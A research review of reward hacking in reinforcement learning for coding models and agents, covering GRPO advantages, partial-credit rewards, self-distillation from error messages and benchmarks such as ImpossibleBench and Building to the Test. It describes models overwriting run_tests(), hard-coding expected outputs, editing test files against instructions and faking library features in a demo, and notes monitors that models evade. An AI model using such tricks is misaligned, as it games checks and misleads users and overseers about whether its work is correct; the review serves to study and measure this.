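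Zhang got a very different result with loopholes that nobody had planted. The experiment compared rewards based on MBPP's few original tests with rewards based on the many extra tests in MBPP+. It used 250 training tasks and five runs of each version, with 400 steps per run. Zhang decided in advance to count a loss of less than 1.5 percentage points on held-out tasks as harmless. The model trained on the weak tests scored 0.20 points lower than the other, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75. The bound also stayed below 1.5 in two other model families.

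The weak tests rewarded wrong programs, giving the model about 8.4 points more training reward than the extra tests would have. In 12 to 14% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so training in those groups reinforced only programs that failed them. Yet the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests hardly changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. Doubling the length of training did not increase it either. On the task with the largest persistent leak, an audit confirmed that 55 programs were wrong, and all 55 were different, so the model had not settled on a trick.

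*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts of RLVR that fit this split. The first is that RLVR tolerates verifier errors and any hacking comes from the starting model. The second is that RLVR amplifies hacking.

Moya and colleagues' condition may explain how both can be true. Most of the wrong programs in Zhang's experiment look like honest attempts that missed something. An update that makes honest attempts more likely will raise the probability of correct and wrong ones together, so the directions C and E nearly coincide and both terms of the condition are small. Listing the trains or rewriting the test is a different way of answering that works on many tasks, so each success makes the trick more likely across all of them.

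Nobody has measured those directions in these experiments, so this explanation is a conjecture. The difference might also be due to scale, since Zhang's models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or much longer training.

### How GRPO scores a lucky hack

All of these training experiments used GRPO, which compares each answer with the others in its group. The result of the comparison is the answer's "advantage":

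advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The larger the advantage in either direction, the larger the change.

If one of a group of 16 programs written for a hard problem uses a loophole and scores 1, while the other fifteen fail and score 0, the average score is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.242. The program that uses the loophole gets an advantage of 0.9375 / 0.242, or 3.87, so a single lucky sample strongly reinforces the loophole.

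Under partial credit, each failed program would score the fraction of tests it passes. If eight of them pass 80% of the tests and seven pass none, the average score rises to 0.46 and the standard deviation to 0.41. The hack still scores 1, but its advantage drops to 1.31.

| Scores in the group of 16 | Advantage of the hack |
|---|---|
| Hack 1, fifteen others 0 | 3.87 |
| Hack 1, three correct programs 1, twelve others 0 | 1.73 |
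| Hack 1, eight others 0.8, seven others 0 | 1.31 |

In the last case, each of the eight near misses also has a positive advantage of 0.82, so the update makes partly working programs more likely as well as the hack.

Partial credit weakens the reinforcement from any rare full score, whether the program is correct or exploits a loophole. If the program that scores 1 is the first fully correct solution the model has found, partial credit cuts its advantage from 3.87 to 1.31 too. Partial credit should therefore slow a sudden takeover by a loophole, but it also slows learning from a rare correct solution.

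### A direct comparison on a one-step bypass

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) made this comparison in actual training runs in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode for 400 steps, with groups of 16, and repeated the training with ten random seeds.

The model could read in the prompt that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate its program. If the model defined its own function with that name, its version replaced the real one. Even an empty version worked, because it never reported a failure. The all-or-nothing reward gave a program 3 points for passing every test, while partial credit gave it 3 points multiplied by the share of tests it passed. Both added half a point for code that compiled, and both gave the full amount for a successful overwrite.

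Hacking became widespread slightly later under partial credit, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model found its first hack no later, but hacking then took longer to spread. The first 50 hacks also had a lower average advantage under partial credit, as the calculation above predicts. By the end of training, hacking was about as common under both rewards, and the model solved only a slightly larger share of problems with partial credit. Wong and colleagues say the experiment did not produce clear results.

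On these problems, the model ended up hacking in every unmonitored run with the standard reward, so partial credit could hardly have raised the final rate of hacking. It could have made hacking take over sooner, but it did not.

A related experiment by Wong and colleagues further supports the mechanism. They replaced the standard problems, on which the model's starting performance was 20%, with an easier set on which it was 49%. Correct programs appeared more often in each group and raised the average, as in the second row of the table. Hacking took over in 60% of the unmonitored runs instead of all of them, and it began about 70 steps later on average. Extending the easy runs to 800 steps made almost no difference, so the easier problems did not just delay hacking. A higher group average may therefore protect against a bypass when the average is higher because the model can solve the problems.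 The same study found that monitors that give the model more learning signal suppress hacking more effectively, but models also evade them more often.

In two runs with partial credit, one with the loophole and one without, the model's responses suddenly grew until they all hit the length limit, and it stopped producing correct programs. Wong and colleagues think partial scores sometimes gave a partly correct program a lower advantage than a long, degenerate one. They saw no such collapse under the all-or-nothing reward unless a monitor was also penalising the model.

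The loophole in this comparison gives full reward the first time a model exploits it successfully. Partial credit cannot guide a model towards a loophole like this, because there is no intermediate step to reward.

### Loopholes that pay test by test

Partial credit, however, could lead a model to hard-code the expected answers even when pass/fail reward would almost never do so. As an invented example, suppose a suite has ten tests, and each program the model writes has an independent 1 in 20 chance of hard-coding the right answer to any given test. Under pass/fail reward, a program must hard-code all ten answers to earn anything, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10 trillion. Under partial credit, about 40% of programs would hard-code at least one answer and earn something for it. Training could then reinforce those programs and add more hard-coded answers later.

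The model must still get the expected answers from somewhere, because a partial score gives the number of tests a program passed but not their contents. Training may also give the model little opportunity to memorise the answers to a particular problem. In the experiment by Wong and colleagues, each problem came up only about six times in 400 steps.

Reward could more easily teach a habit that works across problems, such as copying the examples in the prompt or always giving the same answer. In the leap-year suite, `return True` passes two of the three tests, and so does the sincere attempt that wrongly excludes every century year. Both programs get the same reward under partial credit and none under pass/fail.

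Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostics*, trained models to write programs in less common languages such as Lua and Fortran, with a reward for passing every test. They also tried a smaller reward for code that passed only the public tests, and another for code that ran without an error but gave the wrong output. Models usually found a way to collect either of these smaller rewards without solving the problem. They hard-coded answers to the public tests or submitted empty programs, and sometimes described the result as a "draft answer".

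Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues give figures only for partial credit awarded to programs that run without an error. They trained Qwen3-4B to write Lua, giving 1 point to a program that passed all the tests and 0.2 to one that ran without an error but failed. During training, the reward from these 0.2-point programs rose faster than the reward from correct ones. Many of the programs the researchers inspected ignored the problem and just printed a fixed string such as "0". On held-out problems from the same source, two models trained this way solved 13.3% and 15.6% of them, compared with 24.8% for a model trained on pass/fail reward.

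The gap was smaller on a second benchmark, where the two models scored 18.6% and 20.2% and the pass/fail model scored 23.0%. Two other pass/fail runs with the same main settings scored 19.9% and 21.6% on that benchmark, so part of the gap may be due to chance.

Any program that failed without crashing could earn the 0.2-point reward, no matter how many tests it passed. This partial reward created a new loophole, so the model did not need to find an existing gap in the tests. A program that prints "0" could earn 0.2 points this way, but under pass/fail reward it earns nothing unless every expected answer is 0.

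Wong and colleagues describe a similar case outside programming. A model answering medical questions earned 1 point for matching a physician's answer, and half a point for a wrong answer that matched the patient's suggestion. It learned to agree with patients, although a correct answer earned twice as many points.

*Agnostics* reports the closest case to hard-coding tests one at a time, a reward for passing public tests, but gives no rates. None of these experiments counts hard-coded answers under both pass/fail and per-test reward with the same problems and visible examples, so the null result on `run_tests()` should not be extended to hard-coding.

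### When partial credit rewards the wrong progress

Rewarding the share of tests passed can point training in an unhelpful direction, even without hard-coding. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem and proposed a corrected reward called VeRPO. The study used Qwen3-8B and about 7,400 competitive programming problems, with an average of 104 tests each.

In 60 to 70% of the groups in this training, pass/fail reward gave every answer the same reward, usually because the problem was too hard or too easy. The advantages in those groups were all zero, so the model learned nothing from them. Partial credit makes such ties less common.

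But most tests are easy. On 53% of the problems, more than 90% of the tests were easy enough that over 80% of the model's programs passed them before training. Suppose a suite has 100 easy tests and 10 hard ones. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, while program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones. A passes 82% of all the tests and B passes 50%, so training favours A even though only B passes any hard tests.

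Tests that every program passes are harmless, because they raise the group average by as much as they raise each score. Large numbers of tests that most but not all programs pass do cause problems. VeRPO gives a test less weight when many programs pass it, and lowers the weight further when the suite contains many tests of similar difficulty. Under these weights, B scores about three times as much as A. VeRPO also keeps a separate reward for passing the whole suite.

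Wang and colleagues compared several rewards, giving the model up to four attempts at each problem and the results of running its code between attempts. The figures are the percentages of problems solved on five benchmarks.

| Reward | HumanEval+ | BigCodeBench, full | BigCodeBench, hard | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 91.2 | 60.9 | 43.3 | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Share of tests passed | 91.7 | 59.5 | 43.5 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
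| Share of tests passed, plus reward for a full pass | 92.1 | 61.2 | 44.3 | 32.0 | 35.8 |
| VeRPO | 93.1 | 62.5 | 45.7 | 33.1 | 40.4 |

Rewarding only the share of tests passed worked worse than a pass/fail reward on three benchmarks, including the hardest problems, and marginally better on the other two. Adding a reward for a full pass made it better than pass/fail on all five. Part of that improvement came from other changes Wang and colleagues made to the full-pass reward, such as a discount for taking more attempts. With those changes and no per-test credit, the model solved 34.7% of the Codeforces problems.

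These figures show how many problems the models solved, but not how their programs failed. A model would do badly on new problems if it had learned either to hard-code answers or to focus on passing easy tests. Wang and colleagues' analysis favours the easy-test explanation, but they did not count hard-coded programs. VeRPO's success shows that partial credit need not lower performance if the reward gives proper weight to hard tests and complete solutions.

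*RefineRL* (2026) takes a simpler approach to the same problem. It counts the tests a program passes before its first failure, divides by the total, and squares the result. A program that passes the first 90 of 100 tests earns 0.81, and one that passes only the first 10 earns 0.01. The early steps of a test-by-test exploit therefore earn almost nothing compared with a complete solution.

But GRPO can cancel that protection because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If one program in a group of 16 scores 0.01 and the rest score 0, its advantage is 3.87, the same as a full bypass would receive among fifteen failures. On a problem where no other program earns any reward, one that hard-codes the first few tests would get the largest possible advantage. VeRPO leaves out the division, so a reward of 0.01 has a hundredth of the effect of a reward of 1.

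## What happens when models are trained on error messages and failing tests?

Training with a pass/fail reward discards the error messages and failing inputs that a test run prints. Several newer methods use this text in training, and they can raise the number of programs that pass, sometimes after far fewer attempts. But most studies report only pass rates, so they don't show how many of the additional passes are incorrect programs that the tests fail to catch.

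### From an error message to new weights

In January 2026, Hübotter and colleagues introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the predictions of another, the teacher. In SDPO the teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student with extra text in its prompt. Each training step in the coding experiments went as follows:

1. The student wrote eight programs for each of 32 problems, without any feedback.
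2. The test environment ran the programs. For a wrong answer, it printed the input, the program's output and the expected output. For a crash, it printed the error and the last input.
3. The training software built a prompt for the teacher. If any of the eight programs had passed, the prompt contained a passing program under the label "Correct solution". Otherwise it contained the error message.
4. The teacher read this prompt and then the student's original program. It wrote nothing new, but computed how likely it would have been to choose each token.
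5. Training moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The push on each possible next token depends on how far the two disagree:

advantage = log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

GRPO gives every token in a program the same advantage, so it penalizes the good lines of a failed program as much as the bad ones. SDPO can instead target just the place where the teacher would have written something else.

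The leap-year attempt `year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0` fails on 2000. At the end of that line, the student might give `or` a probability of 5%, while the teacher, whose input includes the failure message, might give it 40%. The advantage of `or` would then be log(40/5) = log 8, about 2.1.

This update doesn't determine what comes after `or`, because the failed program ended there. In a later attempt the student might add the 400-year rule or a special case for 2000, and the verifier accepts either. If the program with the special case is the only one in its group that passes, it goes into the teacher's prompt as the "correct solution" for the other seven. An accepted error can spread through SDPO this way even when the teacher's prompt contains no error message.

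Passing programs also contributed much of the improvement in the experiments. After 60 steps, Qwen3-8B solved 39.9% of the problems when the teacher's prompts contained only error messages, 42.6% with only passing programs, and 48.3% with both.

### Training on the second attempt

A month later, Song and colleagues published a method in which a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, answers a question, a much larger model criticises the answer, and the small model writes an actual second attempt. Training then treats the second answer as a response to the original question, without the critique. The second answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If a quarter of the first attempts were right, a correct second answer gets an advantage of 0.75. Comparing second answers only with one another would give no signal when all were right, which is when the critiques have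 helped most.

On Knights and Knaves, a puzzle about who is lying, the untrained model solved 5.8% of the problems on its first attempt. Ordinary GRPO raised this to 37.3%, and training on second attempts raised it to 80.2%. The gain over GRPO was much smaller on MATH500, a set of competition problems, where GRPO scored 52.6% and training on second attempts scored 54.8%. A variant that trained the model to predict the critique scored higher still, with 88.0% on Knights and Knaves and 56.7% on MATH500.

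This method could train a special case into the weights more directly than SDPO does. If the second attempt at `is_leap` adds `year == 2000`, it earns the full reward, and training makes the model more likely to write that line even when it sees no failure message. The experiments don't test this, because they used puzzles, mathematics and creative writing, with critiques from a language model instead of a test suite.

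Other methods train the model to make better use of feedback that it will still have after training. *MURPHY* (2025), for example, extends GRPO to a series of attempts at one programming problem, where the model sees test results between attempts.

### A second look at SDPO's gains

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score after a quarter as many generated programs. But the final evaluation used the same 131 problems as training. Training feedback came from a random half of each problem's tests, and the final evaluation used all of them.

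Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* with half the problems held out for testing. They trained three models for 200 steps, with four runs each. On the held-out problems, GRPO raised the models' scores by 2.6 to 4.9 percentage points, while SDPO lowered them by 2.5 points for Qwen3-8B, 0.5 for Qwen3-14B and 9.9 for Olmo-3-7B.

They also scored programs for the training problems separately on the training tests and on held-out tests. The difference between the two pass rates is a lower bound on the share of programs that passed the training tests but failed a held-out one.

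| Model and training steps | GRPO: training tests / held-out tests | Gap | SDPO: training tests / held-out tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 80 | 43.8 / 41.2 | 2.6 | 48.6 / 44.1 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, 200 | 50.9 / 46.2 | 4.7 | 48.9 / 44.0 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, 80 | 45.4 / 41.8 | 3.6 | 49.2 / 43.0 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, 200 | 54.1 / 49.2 | 4.9 | 51.9 / 45.4 | 6.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B, 80 | 39.7 / 36.2 | 3.5 | 52.9 / 48.5 | 4.4 |

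Before training, the gap was close to zero for Qwen3-8B and about one point for Qwen3-14B, so both methods widened it. After 80 steps, it was wider with SDPO than with GRPO for all three models. For Qwen3-8B, GRPO at 200 steps had a similar pass rate and gap to SDPO at 80, so SDPO may simply have reached the same mixture of right and wrong programs sooner. For Qwen3-14B, however, SDPO's gap at 80 steps was wider than GRPO's at 200, although GRPO by then passed the training tests more often.

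Of the available figures, these come closest to measuring accepted errors under detailed feedback, but they are weak evidence that the feedback caused the wider gap. The differences are at most 2.6 points, and individual scores had standard deviations of up to 2.4 between runs. SDPO and GRPO also differ in how they update the weights, and the gap doesn't show whether an error is a special case or an ordinary bug.

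### Finding an accepted program sooner

The best-known speed-up from SDPO comes from a different experiment, in which Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on one problem at a time, updating the weights after every 16 attempts, until a program passed. GRPO can't help in this setting because it learns nothing until the first success, but SDPO can learn from the error messages of failed programs.

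On nine very hard problems, SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling or a refinement loop to reach a 22% chance of success. Its advantage was smaller over the whole search, averaging 1,739 attempts against 2,180 for repeated sampling and 2,121 for the refinement loop, with a failed search counted as 2,750 attempts. SDPO found a passing program within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of searches, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for the refinement loop.

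Success here means the verifier accepted the program, so an incorrect program that passed would count as a success. A model that makes many attempts at one problem, and sees failing inputs and expected outputs after each, also has a good opportunity to learn the tests.

If feedback makes a model more likely to use a rare loophole, the loophole tends to appear earlier in training. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 uses the loophole, whatever the problem, and each training step contains 256 attempts, as in SDPO's coding experiments. The loophole then first appears after about 40 steps on average (10,000 / 256). If feedback makes it ten times as likely, it first appears after about 4 steps.

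Feedback could affect whether a still rarer loophole appears at all. If the loophole turns up in one attempt in a million, the chance of seeing it within 80 steps is about 2%. If feedback makes it ten times as likely, the chance is about 19%.

But feedback that helps a model find accepted programs faster may make only the correct ones more likely. Suppose that out of 10,000 attempts, ten are correct and one is an incorrect program that the verifier accepts, so errors make up 9% of accepted programs. If feedback triples the number of correct programs and doesn't change the number of accepted errors, the errors' share falls to 3%. If it triples both, the share stays at 9%, but the first error appears after about 13 steps instead of 40. If it triples the correct programs and multiplies the errors by ten, the share rises to 25%.

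Which of these happens probably depends on the message and the problem. Expected outputs are more useful than crash reports for building a lookup table, and a model has the most reason to build one when there are few tests and it can't find a genuine solution.

The source of the reward matters too. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng et al., 2026) trained an agent to repair software using feedback from a generated test, but the agent's reward also depended on a hidden official test suite. A patch that passed only the generated test would earn less than a real repair. Without any test feedback, the agent fixed 61.2% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, before training and 68.3% after.

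Many errors that verifiers accept are already so common that feedback can hardly make them appear sooner, though it can change how often they occur. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 worked examples from the training data of a coding agent. In 19.4% of them, the patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the real fix on a case that the bug report described.

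### What the weights might keep

A model that passes more tests after training on error messages may have become better at programming or at repairing its mistakes. It may have memorised one test suite, or a solution to one problem. Or it may have picked up a habit of working out what a check requires and writing only that. Each of these would produce a different pattern of results.

| What training stored | Training tests | Held-out tests, same problems | New problems |
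|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to particular tests | Better | No better | No better |
| Solutions to particular problems | Better | Better | No better |
| General programming skill | Better | Better | Better |
| A habit of inferring the check | Better | Little or no better | More accepted errors |

If a model learned only to repair errors, that skill would show up only when it had an error message to work from, as in the two-step dialogues where Song and colleagues first tried standard reinforcement learning.

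The results of Adhinarta and colleagues fit the second row best. Between 76 and 91% of SDPO's gain carried over to held-out tests of the same problems, but none carried over to new problems. After SDPO, the models also wrote fewer distinct programs for each training problem than after GRPO. Adhinarta and colleagues suggest that a program that passes the training tests is usually correct, so a model that memorises it also passes the held-out tests. With weaker tests, the model could memorise incorrect programs.

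There is a theoretical reason to expect memorisation. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) argues that a student can't fully match a teacher that has information the student lacks. The student improves at first, but then starts to associate each question with the hidden information, and its performance declines. *DemoPSD* (2026) applies this argument to SDPO.

But hidden information doesn't always reach the weights. *PAST* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which none does. The answer is a string of ten bits, and the verifier accepts it only if all the bits are equal. A student that picks bits at random succeeds once in 512 attempts on average. The teacher is given the last bit of the student's finished attempt and predicts that bit at every position, so it would succeed every time if it wrote the answer itself. But the last bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever came before it. Over many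 attempts, the teacher's predictions average out to equal odds of 0 and 1, so the student learns nothing.

Messages from a fixed test suite don't average out in this way. If 2000 is the only century year in the leap-year tests, every program that fails on it produces nearly the same message, so the updates can keep pushing the model in the same direction.

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of these methods, rates extra information as riskier the more it presupposes the solution, and classes error feedback as partial. That ranking concerns memorised solutions. The risk that a model exploits loopholes also depends on how much a message reveals about the check, and a failing input with its expected output can reveal a lot about the check but little about the general rule.

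The habit of inferring the check is the hardest of these to detect, because it may not help the model pass. *X-Coder* (2026) examined 700 programs written by a model trained with reinforcement learning. Sixty showed signs of hacking, mostly hard-coded sample inputs and outputs, but 59 of the 60 failed every hidden test. Pass rates would therefore have revealed almost none of this behavior. Counting such programs before and after training would show whether training had taught the model to write them.

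### An attempt to teach hacking

In *Investigating reward hacking*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI tried directly to make models learn loopholes. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, and gave each problem a verifier that its exploit would fool. A separate, secure verifier checked whether a program really worked. The exploits ranged from inserting a particular string in a comment to altering the test inputs before the verifier computed its expected answers. Each problem description contained a hint from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.

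The group mainly trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. It tried single attempts, several attempts with feedback on the first, different mixtures of exploits, and different training settings. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. In one run, the gap between the weak and secure verifiers' scores grew about a fifth as fast as the reward, and some of that gap came from honest programs with bugs that the weak verifier missed.

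These runs show that feedback across several attempts isn't always enough to teach hacking quickly. EleutherAI doesn't report separate hacking rates for the runs with and without this feedback, so we can't tell from them whether it had any effect.

The choice of model may partly explain the result. In a later experiment, the group fine-tuned models on worked examples of 13 exploits and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35%. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5%.

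But Qwen models can learn to hack from reward alone. In an experiment by Wong and colleagues, Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite `run_tests()`, which worked on every problem. EleutherAI's problems had many different exploits, so success on one may have taught the models little about the next.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have varied only the feedback text during training and counted the accepted errors that resulted. Three experiments come close.

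Song and colleagues found that training on second attempts worked less well when they replaced the critiques with a single sentence stating whether the answer was correct. The content of the critiques therefore mattered, but they measured only accuracy. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) used SDPO to train a 120-billion-parameter model on KernelBench, a set of tasks in writing code for graphics processors. The model scored 26.3% with feedback from running its code and 30.4% without it, but the paper also did not count wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. Adhinarta and colleagues used held-out tests, but they compared two training methods that differ in more than the feedback.

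Adhinarta and colleagues also tested whether the information given to the teacher caused the student's improvement, a control that a direct experiment would need. They used a related method in which the teacher reads a reference solution to a mathematics problem and reasons at length, while the student answers without that reasoning. Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 19.3% to 33.1%. It rose to 33.2% when they gave the teacher the solution to a different problem, and to 44.6% when they gave it no solution. The student had learned from the teacher to reason at length, and the solutions had contributed nothing.

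A direct experiment on code could keep the model, problems, tests and update rule fixed, and change only the message the teacher reads. One group of runs would get "failed", another the type of error, and a third the failing input with its expected output. A fourth would get a failing input from an unrelated problem, to check whether the content of the message matters. The teacher's prompts would have to leave out passing programs, since these can by themselves spread errors that the tests miss. Researchers could then use held-out tests and read the code to see whether the third group produced more special cases than the others, and whether it also did so on new problems with weak tests.

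## Do coding agents game tests more when they see which ones fail?

Coding agents mostly get test feedback in refinement loops, which don't change the model's weights. But if the feedback leads an agent to game the tests, the user still gets a wrong program.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found more cheating when agents could submit repeatedly and read feedback, and *Building to the Test* found that agents neglected the requested product when they could run the tests. Both comparisons changed more than the detail of the feedback. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) changed only what the model could read about a test, but it had too few patches to detect any but a very large effect.

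### More attempts at an impossible task

ImpossibleBench takes ordinary coding tasks and makes a test contradict the task description. Suppose the tests for a leap-year function correctly require False for 1900. A "one-off" change makes that test require True. A "conflicting" change keeps the correct test and adds a second one that requires True, so no ordinary function can pass both. Passing requires violating the task in either case, so the pass rate measures how often a model cheats.

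Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests for 103 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 real software issues from SWE-bench Verified. For the real issues, Zhong and colleagues discarded any alteration that still let the developers' original fix or an empty patch pass. The agents could read and edit the test files, but their prompt included instructions not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the task.

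Many agents cheated anyway. On the real issues, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones, but it passed only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. To satisfy contradictory tests, Claude Sonnet 3.7 once wrote a function that counted its own calls and returned a different answer the second time. GPT-5 wrote an object type that compared equal to any string. On the conflicting issues, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the test files.

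By default, each agent could submit up to ten times and got feedback on the failed tests after each submission. Zhong and colleagues compared this with allowing only one submission. Averaged over the models, repeated submissions raised the pass rate on the unaltered issues from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the conflicting versions from 33% to 38%.

Cheating therefore rose by more percentage points than ordinary success did. But the two figures come from different tasks, so they don't show what share of a user's accepted patches would be wrong. The 83% may also include some cheats. An automated monitor flagged some of the passing runs on unaltered tasks. Zhong and colleagues read some of those flagged runs, and most were real attempts to cheat.

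The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the agents with more feedback had more attempts. Even if an agent's inclination to cheat stayed the same, it would succeed at cheating more often in ten tries than in one. The agents could also read the tests from the start, so failure messages gave them little information they couldn't have worked out already.

Zhong and colleagues suggest that models may become more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail. If so, the failures themselves lead to cheating, and the wording of the error message hardly matters. Alternatively, a detailed message may lead to cheating by showing the agent what to fake. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment must change the message without changing the number of attempts.

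### The same loop with the test shown or hidden

Ahmed and colleagues at IBM ran such an experiment on 449 real issues from SWE-bench Verified. For each issue, one system wrote a patch and another wrote a test from the issue's description. If the patch failed the test, a model had up to 15 rounds to revise it. The researchers then used the project's official tests, which the model never saw, to check whether accepted patches had fixed the issue. This measure resembles the gap between visible and held-out tests in SpecBench.

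The generated test was often a poor substitute for the official ones. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first patch passed the generated test on 229 issues, but 50 of those patches were wrong. The other 220 issues went through three versions of the refinement loop, each with different feedback. In the fullest version, the model received the test's code along with hints, such as the line that was probably faulty and the relevant line of the issue. The second version included the hints but not the test, and the third included only whether the patch had passed. Ahmed and colleagues did the same with GPT-4o.

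| Model | What the model saw | Newly accepted patches | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Test and hints | 22 | 8 | 14 | 64% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Hints only | 18 | 5 | 13 | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Pass/fail only | 14 | 6 | 8 | 57% |
| GPT-4o | Test and hints | 22 | 9 | 13 | 59% |
| GPT-4o | Hints only | 17 | 5 | 12 | 71% |
| GPT-4o | Pass/fail only | 16 | 5 | 11 | 69% |

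Claude's share of wrong patches was 6.5 percentage points higher when it saw the test than when it got pass/fail feedback, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of −26 to +39 points. If the type of feedback made no difference, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 74% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.74). An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size would require nearly 900 newly accepted patches per condition, about twice the number of issues in the whole set.

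GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, with a lower share of wrong patches when it could see the test. Across both models, the share was 61% with the test shown and 63% with pass/fail feedback. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that seeing the test made accepted patches less reliable, but it can't rule out a large effect in either direction.

The two models together produced more wrong patches when shown the test (27) than with pass/fail feedback (19), and also more correct ones (17 compared with 11).

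Even the increase in the number of wrong patches could be due to chance. Each version of the loop ran on the same issues, so statistical significance depends on how many issues changed outcome between versions. For Claude, the difference between 14 and 8 would be significant at the 5% level only if all eight issues with wrong patches under pass/fail feedback were also among the 14. Ahmed and colleagues don't report the overlap.

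In every version, more than half of the newly accepted patches were wrong, compared with about a fifth of Claude's first patches that passed. Much of this difference is probably due to the choice of issues, because refinement covered only cases where the first patch and the generated test disagreed. These issues were likely to be harder or to have worse tests. With Claude and the fullest feedback, refinement also replaced two correct patches with wrong ones.

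The model in the loop could also revise the generated test instead of the patch. With the fullest feedback, Claude changed the test in 4 of its 22 newly accepted cases and GPT-4o in 6 of 22, so some acceptances came at least partly from changing the test.

Ahmed and colleagues also tried refinement with the official tests instead of the generated ones. Of the 223 Claude patches that then passed, 13 broke other functions that the project's older tests covered, as did 22 of the 194 GPT-4o patches. These rates are low partly because a patch that passes the official tests has already met most of the standard for a correct fix. Still, the results show that a model can pass good tests of the requested change and break something else.

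### Naming the failing tests

A larger experiment separates the effect of more detailed feedback from the effect of extra attempts, though it measures whether agents repair their code, not whether they cheat. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave agents chains of 20 coding requests, each building on the last, and checked the code against hidden tests. When a request failed, they restored the code as the agent had left it and told the agent that verification had failed. One version of the message also included the names of the failing tests.

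| Model | Repaired in one round, bare message | Repaired in one round, tests named | Repaired within four rounds, bare message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 30.0% | 46.4% | 47.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 29.5% | 46.8% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 44.5% | 28.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 12.6% | 37.1% | 14.4% |

GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 continued the conversation in which they had written the faulty code, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol started a new one. For the first pair, naming the failed tests once helped about as much as three rounds of the bare failure message. For the second pair, it helped more than four rounds, so the names contributed something that repeated failure messages did not.

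Naming the failing tests also led agents to break working code more often. With the tests named, 12.0% of Claude Opus 5.5's repair rounds broke a test that should have kept passing, compared with 7.2% under the bare message. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the rates were 12.6% and 4.9%. Cuadron and Gupta attribute this to larger changes to the code. Per repair, however, agents did less damage when the tests were named. Claude Opus 5.5 had about 27 damaging rounds for every 100 repairs with the tests named and 43 under the bare message, while GPT-6.1 Sol had 34 and 39.

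The tests named in the message were among those used to judge the repair. A patch that passed them with a special case would have counted as a success, so these results can't show whether naming the tests also encouraged gaming.

### When the tests run against a demo

In *Building to the Test*, a Microsoft team asked agents to rebuild an interactive data table written in React as a reusable Angular library. React and Angular are both frameworks for web interfaces. The team gave the agents the working original as their specification and prepared 222 tests of its behaviour, such as sorting rows or resizing columns.

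The agents with access to the tests could run them any number of times. Each run returned each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code. This corresponds to the richest feedback in the counting bound's table, although it included no failing inputs or expected values.

The tests ran in a browser against a demo application, because a library's behaviour is visible only when an application uses it. An agent could therefore pass every sorting test by writing the sorting code in the demo, even if the library's own sorting code did nothing or did not exist. A user who installed that library would get no working sort function.

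Two agents, running on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each made three attempts under three conditions. In the first condition, they had no tests. In the second, they could run the tests, and the prompt described them as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the third, they could also run the tests, but the prompt left out that warning and some of the guidance on how to work. After each run, the team inspected four parts of the library: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. The table shows the scores out of 222 and the number of runs in which the library lacked at least one of these parts or the demo bypassed it.

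| Agent | No tests | Tests, with the warning | Tests, without the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 165–189; 0 of 3 runs | 222; 0 of 3 runs | 222; 2 of 3 runs |
| GPT-5.5 | 148–173; 0 of 3 runs | 161–222; 2 of 3 runs | 221–222; 3 of 3 runs |

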